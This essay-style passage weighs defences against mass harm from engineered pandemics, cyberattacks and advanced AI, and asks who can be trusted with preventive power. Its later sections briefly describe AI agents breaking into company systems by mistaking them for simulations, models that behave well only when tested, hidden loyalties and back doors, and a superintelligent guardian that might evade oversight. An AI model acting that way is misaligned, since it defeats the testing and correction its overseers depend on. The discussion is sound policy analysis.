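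Peterson and colleagues favour an "active shield", a network of automatic defences that would detect and respond to attacks with engineered germs or nanotechnology weapons. Its monitors would check each other for faults and reveal nothing to humans unless they detected warning signs agreed in advance. However, Peterson and colleagues concede that preventing biological attacks would take as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. A country that finished its shield early might also attack while its rivals were still exposed, and a rival that feared this might attack first. Peterson and colleagues want all countries to switch the shield on together but see no simple way to arrange it. Unlike an air filter, which protects people without policing anyone, the shield would also have an effective monopoly of force, so it would share many of the dangers of Goertzel's AI nanny.

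The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour defence for a more practical reason. They expect capable AI to remain widely available whatever governments do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Restricting AI models relies on a single chokepoint, which could fail as soon as someone finds a cheaper way to train a model. Secure hospital computers would still help after that, and they also protect against human hackers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central.

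### Why safety is in short supply

Few places have these defences, despite their usefulness. One explanation, from Nielsen (2024) in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, is that markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger, but badly when the harm is slow or falls on strangers. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Refrigerators show both sides of the pattern. Early models sometimes leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safe for the owner but damaged the ozone layer. It took an international treaty to phase them out.

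Protection against a pandemic mostly benefits people who didn't pay for it. A café owner who buys an air filter pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people the customers would otherwise have infected. Governments could pay instead. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government rarely does because resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting an AI company may take only one order from the executive branch.

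Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their computers or other equipment and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would give every organization a reason to improve its security. A small hospital could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but its insurer might refuse to cover the hospital until it secured its computers.

### Slowing a pandemic

A germ has to keep spreading to kill millions, so defenders have a chance to stop it at every infection. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above one and shrinks when R is below one. Suppose that each of three measures cuts transmission by 35%, independently of the others. If R starts at 3, it falls to

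3 × 0.65³ ≈ 0.82

and the outbreak dies out, although no single measure would have stopped it. The starting values in the table are approximate.

| Disease | R with no measures | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Covid-19 in early 2020 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.27 | 0.82 |
| A more contagious virus | 6 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Measles, if nobody is immune | 15 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

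Something like this happened in the winter of 2020–21. Measures that only slowed Covid-19 nearly eliminated flu. American laboratories found flu in about 0.2% of the samples they tested, compared with a peak above 20% in an ordinary winter. One flu lineage, B/Yamagata, seems to have died out, with no confirmed case since March 2020. But those measures included closing schools and borders, which hardly anyone would accept permanently. The defences below are meant to achieve as much with much less disruption.

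**Cleaner air.** In a standard model, the chance of catching an airborne disease in a room is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the dose. Doubling the flow of clean air halves x. If x is 1, this lowers the risk from 63% to 39%, and doubling the flow again lowers it to 22%. Between 1937 and 1941 the engineer William Wells tested ultraviolet lamps, which kill germs in the air, in schools near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic, about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much less benefit, perhaps because children also caught measles elsewhere, such as on school buses. In 2022 Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found that the risk of Covid-19 transmission was at least 74% lower in those with mechanical ventilation. The study was not randomized,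 so the better-ventilated schools may have differed in other ways.

The cost is modest. The United States has about three million public-school teachers, and giving each of their classrooms two $300 filters would cost $1.8 billion, plus electricity and replacement parts.

**Protective equipment.** Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a randomized trial of masks in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Free cloth and surgical masks, along with encouragement to wear them, raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13% to 42%. Confirmed cases of Covid-19 with symptoms fell by about 9%, even though most people still didn't wear one properly. A reusable rubber respirator seals against the face and, if it fits, lets in no more than about a tenth of the particles. It costs roughly $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Equipping everyone on Earth would cost about $240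 billion, about a fifth of the yearly cost of Bostrom's surveillance system. Respirators could keep power stations and food deliveries running during a pandemic far worse than Covid-19, but only if people already had them when it began.

**Early detection.** In spring 2020 Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the coronavirus in sewage from New Haven, Connecticut. Its level rose six to eight days before the number of reported positive tests did. If cases double every three days, a warning six days earlier lets health officials respond when there are a quarter as many infections. Peccia's team knew which virus to look for, but to find an unknown one, laboratories have to read all the genetic material in a sample and recognize that something unfamiliar is spreading.

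**Fast vaccines.** Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its Covid-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and approval took most of the rest of the year. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that may be slow, because if infections double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. If clean air and respirators lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only 32 cases by then.

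An engineered germ might also defeat the vaccines people already have. In the 2000s, scientists accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice (Nielsen, 2025, *ASI existential risk*). Filters and respirators are harder to evade, because they remove airborne particles regardless of the genes inside them. But they do little against diseases that don't spread through the air, so an attacker who knew about these defences might choose such a disease.

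Defenders can also make dangerous germs harder to obtain without exposing legitimate research. Nielsen describes a prototype from the SecureDNA collaboration that checks DNA orders in encrypted form, so the screening service never learns what a customer is making. Companies could also keep encrypted records of these orders. If a suspicious new disease appeared, an outside authority could release the key needed to search the records for a match, much as a judge issues a search warrant.

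### Repairing software

A software company can copy a fix to every computer in the world for almost nothing, while each room needs its own air filter. But computer owners still have to install the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the update.

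Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders have coped with this kind of change before. Around 2000, a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping websites. Programmers responded with better browsers, automatic updates and rewards for people who reported flaws. They also built "fuzzers", which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find far more flaws than a person could, and anyone can download them. Yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do and can test them before release.

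In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, the finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the partners in Project Glasswing found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploiting flaws is mainly what attackers need. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents also broke into real companies' systems that year, without anyone intending it.

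So far, AI has probably helped well-funded defenders more than anyone else, because they got the best models first. That lead may last only months, since open-weight models are close behind. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to use AI tools.

Finding software flaws faster than programmers can repair them can cancel the benefit of finding them. If AI finds 200 serious flaws a week in an organization's software and its programmers repair 50, 7,800 will remain unrepaired after a year. An attacker with a similar model can find many of the same flaws.

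Peterson and colleagues would prefer to build software with far fewer flaws. They say most of the necessary methods have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is to give each program only the permissions it needs, so that a hacked calendar app can't read the owner's email. Another is to prove mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, as engineers have done for seL4, the small core of an operating system. Such a proof holds however clever the attacker is, provided the specification and the hardware are sound.

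Few companies use these methods, because they have already built so much on less secure systems. Peterson and colleagues claim that a security measure is very unlikely to be widely adopted if it costs even 3% more. They would introduce secure parts gradually, as cities reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when the owners renovate. They would secure the US power grid first, since an attack on it could leave several states without electricity for months. AI models have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2017, which could make this work cheaper.

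### Whether attacking is cheaper than defending

All of this depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of causing a harm with the cost of preventing or absorbing it. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* defines it as a ratio. If an attack costs $3 million and stopping it costs $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. The ratio varies with the technology, the target and what the attacker wants. For example, a filter that prevents infections at low cost gives no protection against a bomb.

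Bostrom thinks some destructive technologies may have no affordable defence. In his story about easy nuclear weapons, people abandon their cities because they cannot protect them. If a bomb cost $1,000 and a shelter cost $10,000 per person, protecting a city of a million people would cost $10 billion, ten million times as much as the bomb. The residents would still have to reach the shelters in time. Nielsen uses the term "dominant" recipe for ruin for a cheap, simple method of mass destruction that beats any plausible defence. He thinks the only protection might be to avoid the research that leads to it. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and nothing in physics requires every weapon to have an equally cheap defence.

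Defenders also have to protect every target, while an attacker needs only one weak one. If each of 10,000 organizations has a 0.1% chance of leaving a dangerous flaw open, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

How much a gap in the defences matters depends on what an attacker can do after getting through it. Breaking into one school's computers harms that school, but breaking into a company that supplies software to thousands of hospitals might harm all of them. Someone releasing a germ can also choose the least protected place, such as a crowded station with poor ventilation. But the germ then has to spread through homes, offices and cities that may be better protected, so gaps are less serious than they would be against a bomb.

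Defending one target can also make an attack on another more attractive. The Course Correct imagines a country that builds walls against one neighbour. Another neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. A government that secretly vaccinated its own people might likewise feel freer to use a germ weapon, which is a good reason to share vaccines widely. The Course Correct accepts that the problem is smaller with lone attackers, because it is clear who is attacking and who is defending.

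Research into defences can also help attackers. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who objected to a programme that looked for animal viruses capable of causing pandemics and ranked them publicly by danger. The programme was meant to help people prepare, but its ranking could have helped an attacker choose a virus. Air filters and respirators carry almost no such risk, because making them requires no new knowledge of deadly germs.

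### What incomplete defences achieve

Supporters of this approach can reply that it need not stop every attack. Suppose ten people each attempt an attack with a 50% chance of success, and each success kills 100 million people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.5 × 100 million, or 500 million deaths. If several partial defences together cut the chance of success to 5% and the deaths from each success to 10 million, the expected toll falls a hundredfold, to five million. The chance that at least one attack succeeds falls from 99.9% to 40%.

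That remaining 40% is still alarming, and with ten times as many attackers it would rise to 99.4%. So lowering s, like lowering p, becomes less useful as N, the number of people able to attack, grows. Lowering D helps however many attackers there are, unless even one success would destroy civilization. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't adapt, but some would look for a method that the defences handle badly.

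The other weakness is that defences may come too late. People have usually made new technology safe by correcting mistakes after they happened, as aircraft makers did after the Comet airliner crashes. Nielsen expects this to keep working in the short term but to fail if AI produces dangerous discoveries faster than institutions can respond. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become so capable that Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments about its limits no longer hold. If so, there may not be time to fit filters in most buildings. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI is still far worse at open-ended research than at tasks with easily checked answers.

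Buterin takes the possibility of rapid progress seriously enough to depart from pure decentralization. If liability rules were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use each week. This would allow more time to build defences, but it would also let any one of those bodies shut down the industry.

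The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* combines the two approaches more cautiously. It recommends delaying broad access to AI abilities that favour attackers while strengthening defences, and warns that resilience should not excuse risks that developers could have prevented. Delay makes sense for biological threats, because a few more years could mean that most hospitals have respirators before an attack, but it would achieve much less if nobody used the time to buy them.

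### How to tell which side is winning

A long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that defences work, because attempts are rare and one success could kill millions. In software, a better test is to compare how quickly attackers use a flaw with how quickly owners repair it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from the release of a repair to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. By that measure, defenders were losing even before the latest AI models. They would be catching up if the typical repair time, including in hospitals and small towns, fell below the time attackers need.

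In biology, researchers can test the defences without a real attack. In 2024, a team at MIT reported that 36 of 38 DNA companies had filled its orders for disguised pieces of the 1918 flu virus. Repeating the test every year would show whether screening was keeping up with attempts to evade it. Governments could also measure how long laboratories take to notice an unfamiliar but harmless sequence secretly added to sewage samples, and how many essential workers have a respirator that fits.

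Researchers could also test defences against ordinary diseases, for example by fitting air filters in randomly chosen schools and counting how many pupils catch flu each winter. Clean air is much easier to evaluate than a detector of would-be mass killers or a drug to prevent mass murder, because there are almost no real cases on which to test those. If infections and the cost of preventing each one both fell year after year, defences against natural germs would be improving. An engineered germ might spread much more easily, so planners would still need a wide margin of safety.

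## Who can be trusted with the power to prevent

An air filter gives its maker no power over the people who use it, but they still have to trust whoever says it works. Other ways to prevent mass harm require much more trust. A ban protects people only if laboratories everywhere obey it, and a surveillance system is safe only if officials use it solely to look for mass killers. Leaving a technology open to everyone means trusting all of them, because one bad person among millions may be enough to cause a disaster.

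| Answer | Who must be trusted | To do what | If the trust is misplaced | Can people reverse the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Everyone able to develop the technology, and the inspectors | Leave it undeveloped | A cheat has a weapon that others lack | Partly, but nobody can erase the knowledge |
| Elite stewardship | The vetted few, and whoever vets them | Guard the technology and not exploit it | An insider attacks, or the group seizes power | Easily for one insider, hardly at all for a government |
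| Universal surveillance | Officials, programmers and every later government | Look only for mass harm | Police hunt dissidents | Yes, while courts and elections still work |
| Automated system | Its builders, and the system itself | Pursue the right goals | It enforces a mistake everywhere | Probably not |
| Moral enhancement | Scientists, and officials who choose the traits | Make people better and not just obedient | People lose the will to object | Perhaps with a drug, less easily with genetic changes |
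| Dispersal | The governments of other settlements | Leave each other alone | War between worlds | Survivors could rebuild |
| Shared defences | Manufacturers and testers | Make products that work | People feel safe when they are not | Usually, by replacing the product |

### Overseers and their overseers

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, "freedom officers" watch the public, while software and supervisors watch the officers. Somebody then has to watch the supervisors, and whoever does that needs watching too. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem about husbands who set guards over their wives, writing that a clever wife would seduce the guards first.

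Extra layers of oversight help if they work independently. If each layer misses 10% of abuses, two layers miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But an inspector who reads only what an earlier inspector approved will miss the same abuses, so together they still miss 10%. Overseers may also protect each other. According to *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of research, powerful people tend to move in the same circles, and their relationships can lead to favouritism and mutual protection.

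The people under supervision can also act against their supervisors. While a US Senate committee was investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners, CIA employees improperly accessed computer files that the committee's staff were using. The agency's inspector general confirmed this in 2014.

A chain of overseers ends with someone nobody supervises, unless the people being overseen also supervise those at the top. In a democracy, voters have this role. They can judge a government by its schools and prices, but they can't judge whether a secret unit stopped the plots it claims to have stopped. Bostrom adds that a world government would be further from the people than national governments, and might drift more easily from the public interest.

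Rivals can also watch each other. Under a 1991 agreement, Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants. The two countries don't need a trustworthy authority above them, because each has its own reasons to catch the other cheating, whereas a single world guardian would have no rival to inspect it.

### Open access or a guardian

Suppose that a dangerous technology is open to everyone, and that each year there is a 0.5% chance of an attack that devastates civilization. The chance of at least one such attack in a century is

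1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

Now suppose that a guardian prevents every attack, but that each year there is a 0.1% chance that the guardian, or someone who captures it, begins to abuse its power permanently. The chance of this happening within a century is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10

The guardian looks about four times safer only if the two disasters are equally bad. If permanent abuse is more than about four times as bad as devastation, open access is better. The last column of the table gives this break-even point for other rates.

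| Yearly chance of devastation | Chance in a century | Yearly chance of permanent abuse | Chance in a century | Open access is better if abuse is worse than devastation by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 0.1% | 10% | 4.1 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 0.01% | 1% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 1% | 63% | 0.6 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.5 |

Over longer periods, it matters more that people can recover from an attack but not from permanent abuse by a guardian. Suppose that rebuilding takes 100 years and that the next attack comes on average 200 years after that. Humanity would spend about a third of its time recovering. Under the guardian, the chance that permanent abuse has begun is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. A guardian that held power for only 50 years would carry a risk of about 5%, which is a strong argument for temporary guardians if the danger is also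 temporary.

However, an attack at Bostrom's threshold would kill over a billion people, and that loss would be permanent even if society rebuilt. Extinction would also be permanent. A tyranny might not last as long as people fear, since every past tyranny eventually weakened or fell.

Nobody has measured how often small groups would carry out devastating attacks, or how often a world guardian would go wrong. No small group has carried out such an attack in the 80 years since the first atomic bombs, but this is weak evidence about the yearly risk. If the yearly chance had been 0.5% throughout, the chance of seeing no attack would still have been 67%. If it had been 0.05%, the chance would have been 96%. There is even less evidence about world guardians, because there has never been one.

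### Experiments on power

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Psychologists have tested the first, weaker claim, usually on students.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly made 162 business students leaders with real control over money. Each leader anonymously divided a sum with one or three followers in the same room. A selfish choice gave the leader 50 extra points but cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a greedier option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39% with one follower and no greedier option, 61% with three followers, 59% with the greedier option, and 78% with both.

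In a second experiment, the participants first voted on how a responsible leader should behave, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish choice. Power still led leaders to make that choice more often. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but power made them more selfish too.

The experiments may show the effect of temptation rather than a change in character caused by power. Three followers split the same total loss, so each lost 20 points instead of 60, and the greedier option tripled the leader's reward. This is still a problem for anyone designing a guardian, because a world authority could gain a great deal by taking a little from each of eight billion people.

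Other experiments have held up less well. In one famous study, people who recalled a time when they had power were more likely to draw an "E" on their foreheads that read correctly to themselves rather than to others. The psychologists took this as evidence that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records that a large replication project found no such effect. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports mixed results and no clear effect overall.

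The fault may lie with priming, a method many of these studies use, in which a small cue or memory is supposed to change how people behave. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* reports that only 17% of 70 close replications of priming experiments, on many topics, produced a significant effect in the original direction. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell found in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* that common priming methods failed even to make people feel more powerful. *When those who know do share* describes three experiments on whether power makes people withhold information from their group. The correlation fell from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third.

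Reviews combining many studies of power have found different effects depending on what they measured. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results covering 14,871 people and found that temporarily feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on helpful behaviour, such as donating or cooperating. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically and people with more status (respect from others) behaved more ethically.

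Powerful people might behave worse because worse people seek power. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) asked 179 working adults to throw a virtual die five times and report the total. The total was always 12, but anyone who reported 14 or more qualified for well-paid extra work. 35% of participants lied. Those with power at work lied more often and scored higher on dominance, a tendency to be forceful and get one's own way. Accounting for dominance reduced the estimated effect of power on lying only from 0.36 to 0.30, so dominance explained little of it, although the effect was no longer statistically significant. Kim and Guinote also ran two experiments in which they assigned power at random, and the results were inconsistent.

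Even a modest tendency for ruthless people to win power could greatly increase their share of powerful posts. If 10% of qualified people are ruthless, and they are five times as likely as others to win such a post, they would hold about 36% of them. Choosing guardians by lot from the qualified people would bring that share back to 10%, though it would not reduce the temptations of the job.

### Rulers without checks

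The students in these experiments controlled only a few dollars, so history may be a better guide to how people use great power. King Leopold II of Belgium is a useful case because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament. In the Congo Free State, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, he answered to nobody, and his agents used hostage-taking, mutilation and killing to force people to collect rubber. Historians disagree about the number of deaths, but many estimates run into the millions. Leopold's character was the same in both countries, so the difference in how he ruled them must lie largely in what others could stop him from doing. Racism made the difference greater, because Leopold and many other Europeans cared far less about Africans than about Europeans.

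Some of the worst disasters under dictators began as mistakes. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions, and false reports of huge harvests made it worse. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told him the policy was going wrong. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials with similar doubts, and the famine continued. A ruler with no checks can punish people for telling the truth, so a mistake can last much longer.

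Some absolute rulers have behaved far better, but a guardian could still be generous to most people and terrible to a minority. Bhutan's king Jigme Singye Wangchuck voluntarily gave up most of his power, and the country held its first parliamentary elections in 2008. In the early 1990s, however, his government had driven out roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people.

### Whether total security could improve a ruler

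Some people who think about advanced AI expect the opposite of Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. They argue that past rulers lived in fear because losing power could mean death for them and their families. Those rulers also needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers flattered them. Someone with an obedient superintelligent AI and no rivals would have none of these problems. Making everyone rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing, and the AI could answer any question honestly. Since most people wish others slightly more good than harm, the ruler might become kinder over centuries of safety and reflection. Supporters concede that a truly cruel person might win control, and they might put the chance of a terrible outcome at 1 to 10%. But they think it would be worse for millions of people to have AI that can invent new weapons.

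It seems that wealth can make a ruler generous without making the ruler willing to share power. Several Gulf monarchies with large oil revenues give their citizens free health care and charge no income tax, but they allow little political opposition and have often treated migrant workers badly.

The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments were also completely secure, since their followers could neither identify nor punish them, and many still took the money. A ruler with unlimited wealth might have no reason to take more, but people also want admiration, obedience and victory over old enemies, which wealth does not satisfy. Comfort can also make people complacent, and a ruler could order the AI to flatter or never ask whether the critics were right.

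Even if the argument is right, it doesn't apply to most proposed guardians. The head of a surveillance agency could do great harm but would still have rivals to fear and a job to lose. Nobody could test the argument safely, because the test would require giving one person power that nobody could take back.

### Checking a machine instead of a person

Engineers can test an AI model in ways that nobody can test a person. They can copy it, put it through millions of staged emergencies, and confirm that the program in use is exactly the one they tested. If it never fails in three million independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such trials is below one in a million. No government could test a police chief this way, and a police chief may change with age, flattery or fear.

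But this figure is weak evidence about situations unlike the trials. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only in tests. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as in 2026, when some of Anthropic's models treated real companies' systems as part of a simulation. A secret loyalty could be very hard to detect. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns readable code into instructions for a computer, without leaving any trace in the compiler's readable code. Inspectors therefore also have to trust the tools and people that produced a program. Copies of a model share its faults, so they might all obey an illegal order that some police officers would refuse.

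Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that overseeing a machine becomes much harder if it is far more intelligent than its overseers. Politicians can supervise a central bank because they can follow its reasoning with some effort, judge its results and replace its managers. Rost tests a superintelligent authority of limited scope against six requirements for good government, such as accountability and the ability to correct it, and finds deep failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the authority's scope and making the whole arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two call for new political theory. Citizens could not understand the reasons for the authority's decisions, and it could interfere in their lives at will. The philosopher Philip Pettit would call that power domination even if the authority never used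 it. Rost also warns that checks which are normally independent would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to understand what the machine is doing.

People can check some results without understanding how a system reached them. In 2015, news reports revealed that undercover testers had got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Inspectors could stage harmless plots and count how many a preventive system caught and how many innocent people it accused. These tests would measure how well the system does its job, but not what it would do if it had a chance to escape control. A machine with one narrow task, such as screening DNA orders, may well be easier to verify than a person, but one that governs the world would probably be harder.

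### Shared keys

One way to depend less on any guardian's character is to require several people to agree before anyone can use a dangerous power. Suppose there are five keyholders, each with an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, and any three can act together. The chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. The second row of numbers to check is how often the keyholders would fail to act in a real emergency. The table assumes that each has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing. The third column adds a 2% chance that one faction controls all five.

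| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt holders can act | With a 2% chance of collusion | Chance that needed action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 24% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 41% |

If keyholders can collude, requiring more than three keys adds almost no protection and makes it much harder to act. It would be more useful to choose keyholders who are unlikely to conspire, such as people from rival countries with different employers and sources of information. But rivals are more likely to refuse out of distrust. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could stop parliament from passing laws, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so.

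The organization that manages the internet's address system divides access to its master keys among several people. Seven people hold keys at each of two sites, and at least three of them must attend before anyone can use the master key there. In February 2020, the organization had to postpone a session because a safe would not open. A delay of a few days was acceptable in that case, but it might not be for an order to stop the release of a pathogen.

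Shared keys protect only against acts that require a key, so honest keyholders cannot stop an engineer who has built another way into the system. They may also approve a bad request if they all rely on the same false report.

### Time limits and narrow mandates

The Roman Republic sometimes gave one man, called a dictator, exceptional power in an emergency, normally for no more than six months. For about three centuries, there is no record of a dictator refusing to step down. But in 82 BC, the general Sulla took the office without a time limit after winning a civil war, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The limit had worked while other Romans had enough soldiers and influence to enforce it.

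Emergency powers can also outlast their purpose through repeated renewal. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981, and kept renewing it until 2012. To make renewal harder, a law could require a larger majority each time, such as 50% of the votes after one year, 60% after two and 70% after three. But if the danger were real and lasting, 31% of legislators could block renewal and leave everyone unprotected.

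Bostrom's argument for preventive policing supports giving a guardian only a narrow mandate, to stop acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The guardian could not suppress most ordinary politics, because even an unpopular protest usually has more than 1% support. But 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, and the rule would not protect a smaller minority whose way of life everyone else condemned. Bostrom also wants the large majority to include powerful interests within a country, which would give a rich minority more protection than a poor one.

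The 99% figure would also be hard to apply literally. In a 2013 poll, 4% of American voters said that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, so a survey might not show 99% agreement on anything. Officials would have to decide what the public condemned, perhaps by using a fixed list of forbidden acts, such as releasing a germ that could cause a pandemic.

Such a list still leaves officials a lot of discretion, because prevention means stopping people before they act. Nearly everyone condemns releasing a deadly germ, but not growing bacteria or buying a fermenter. Officials must guess which buyers are dangerous, and they can abuse that power or may use it for unrelated purposes. In 2008 the council in Poole, an English town, followed a family for three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area, using surveillance powers associated with fighting serious crime.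 A tribunal ruled in 2010 that this was unlawful.

An organization charged with preventing mass harm is easier to hold to its mandate if it lacks the tools to exceed it. For example, the operators of DNA-screening software cannot use it to identify protesters, even if they want to.

### Openness and the right to remove a guardian

Experiments give some support to Brin's proposal to let the public watch the watchers. Zhu and colleagues found that when others could see how people behaved, those who felt powerful were more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect. When nobody could see, they were less helpful by 0.37 standard deviations, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 10 and 13 results. A guardian might therefore behave well in public and badly in secret, so inspectors would need access to the parts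 of its work that the public can't see.

Openness achieves little if nobody can act on what they learn. Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must have the authority to overrule or dissolve a guardian, and must be able to do so with the abilities they already have. A parliament that needed the surveillance system's help to find and arrest its chief would fail this test. In 2016 Yahya Jammeh, the ruler of Gambia, lost an election and refused to leave. He went into exile in January 2017, after neighbouring countries had sent in troops. If a world guardian refused to give up power, there would be no neighbouring countries to send troops against it.

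An attacker could exploit the power to remove a guardian, just as they could exploit the power to correct an automated system. A 30-day dismissal process would give the guardian time to resist, but if the process took only an hour, a false accusation could leave the world unprotected. One compromise would be to immediately suspend the guardian's most dangerous powers, such as the power to arrest people, while basic monitoring continued until a court ruled on the dismissal.

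The guardian will also seem irreplaceable if nobody else can do its job. Governments could avoid this by training several independent teams and rotating them on a fixed schedule. Each new team would have a reason to report its predecessor's abuses, and governments could dismiss a bad team without leaving people unprotected.
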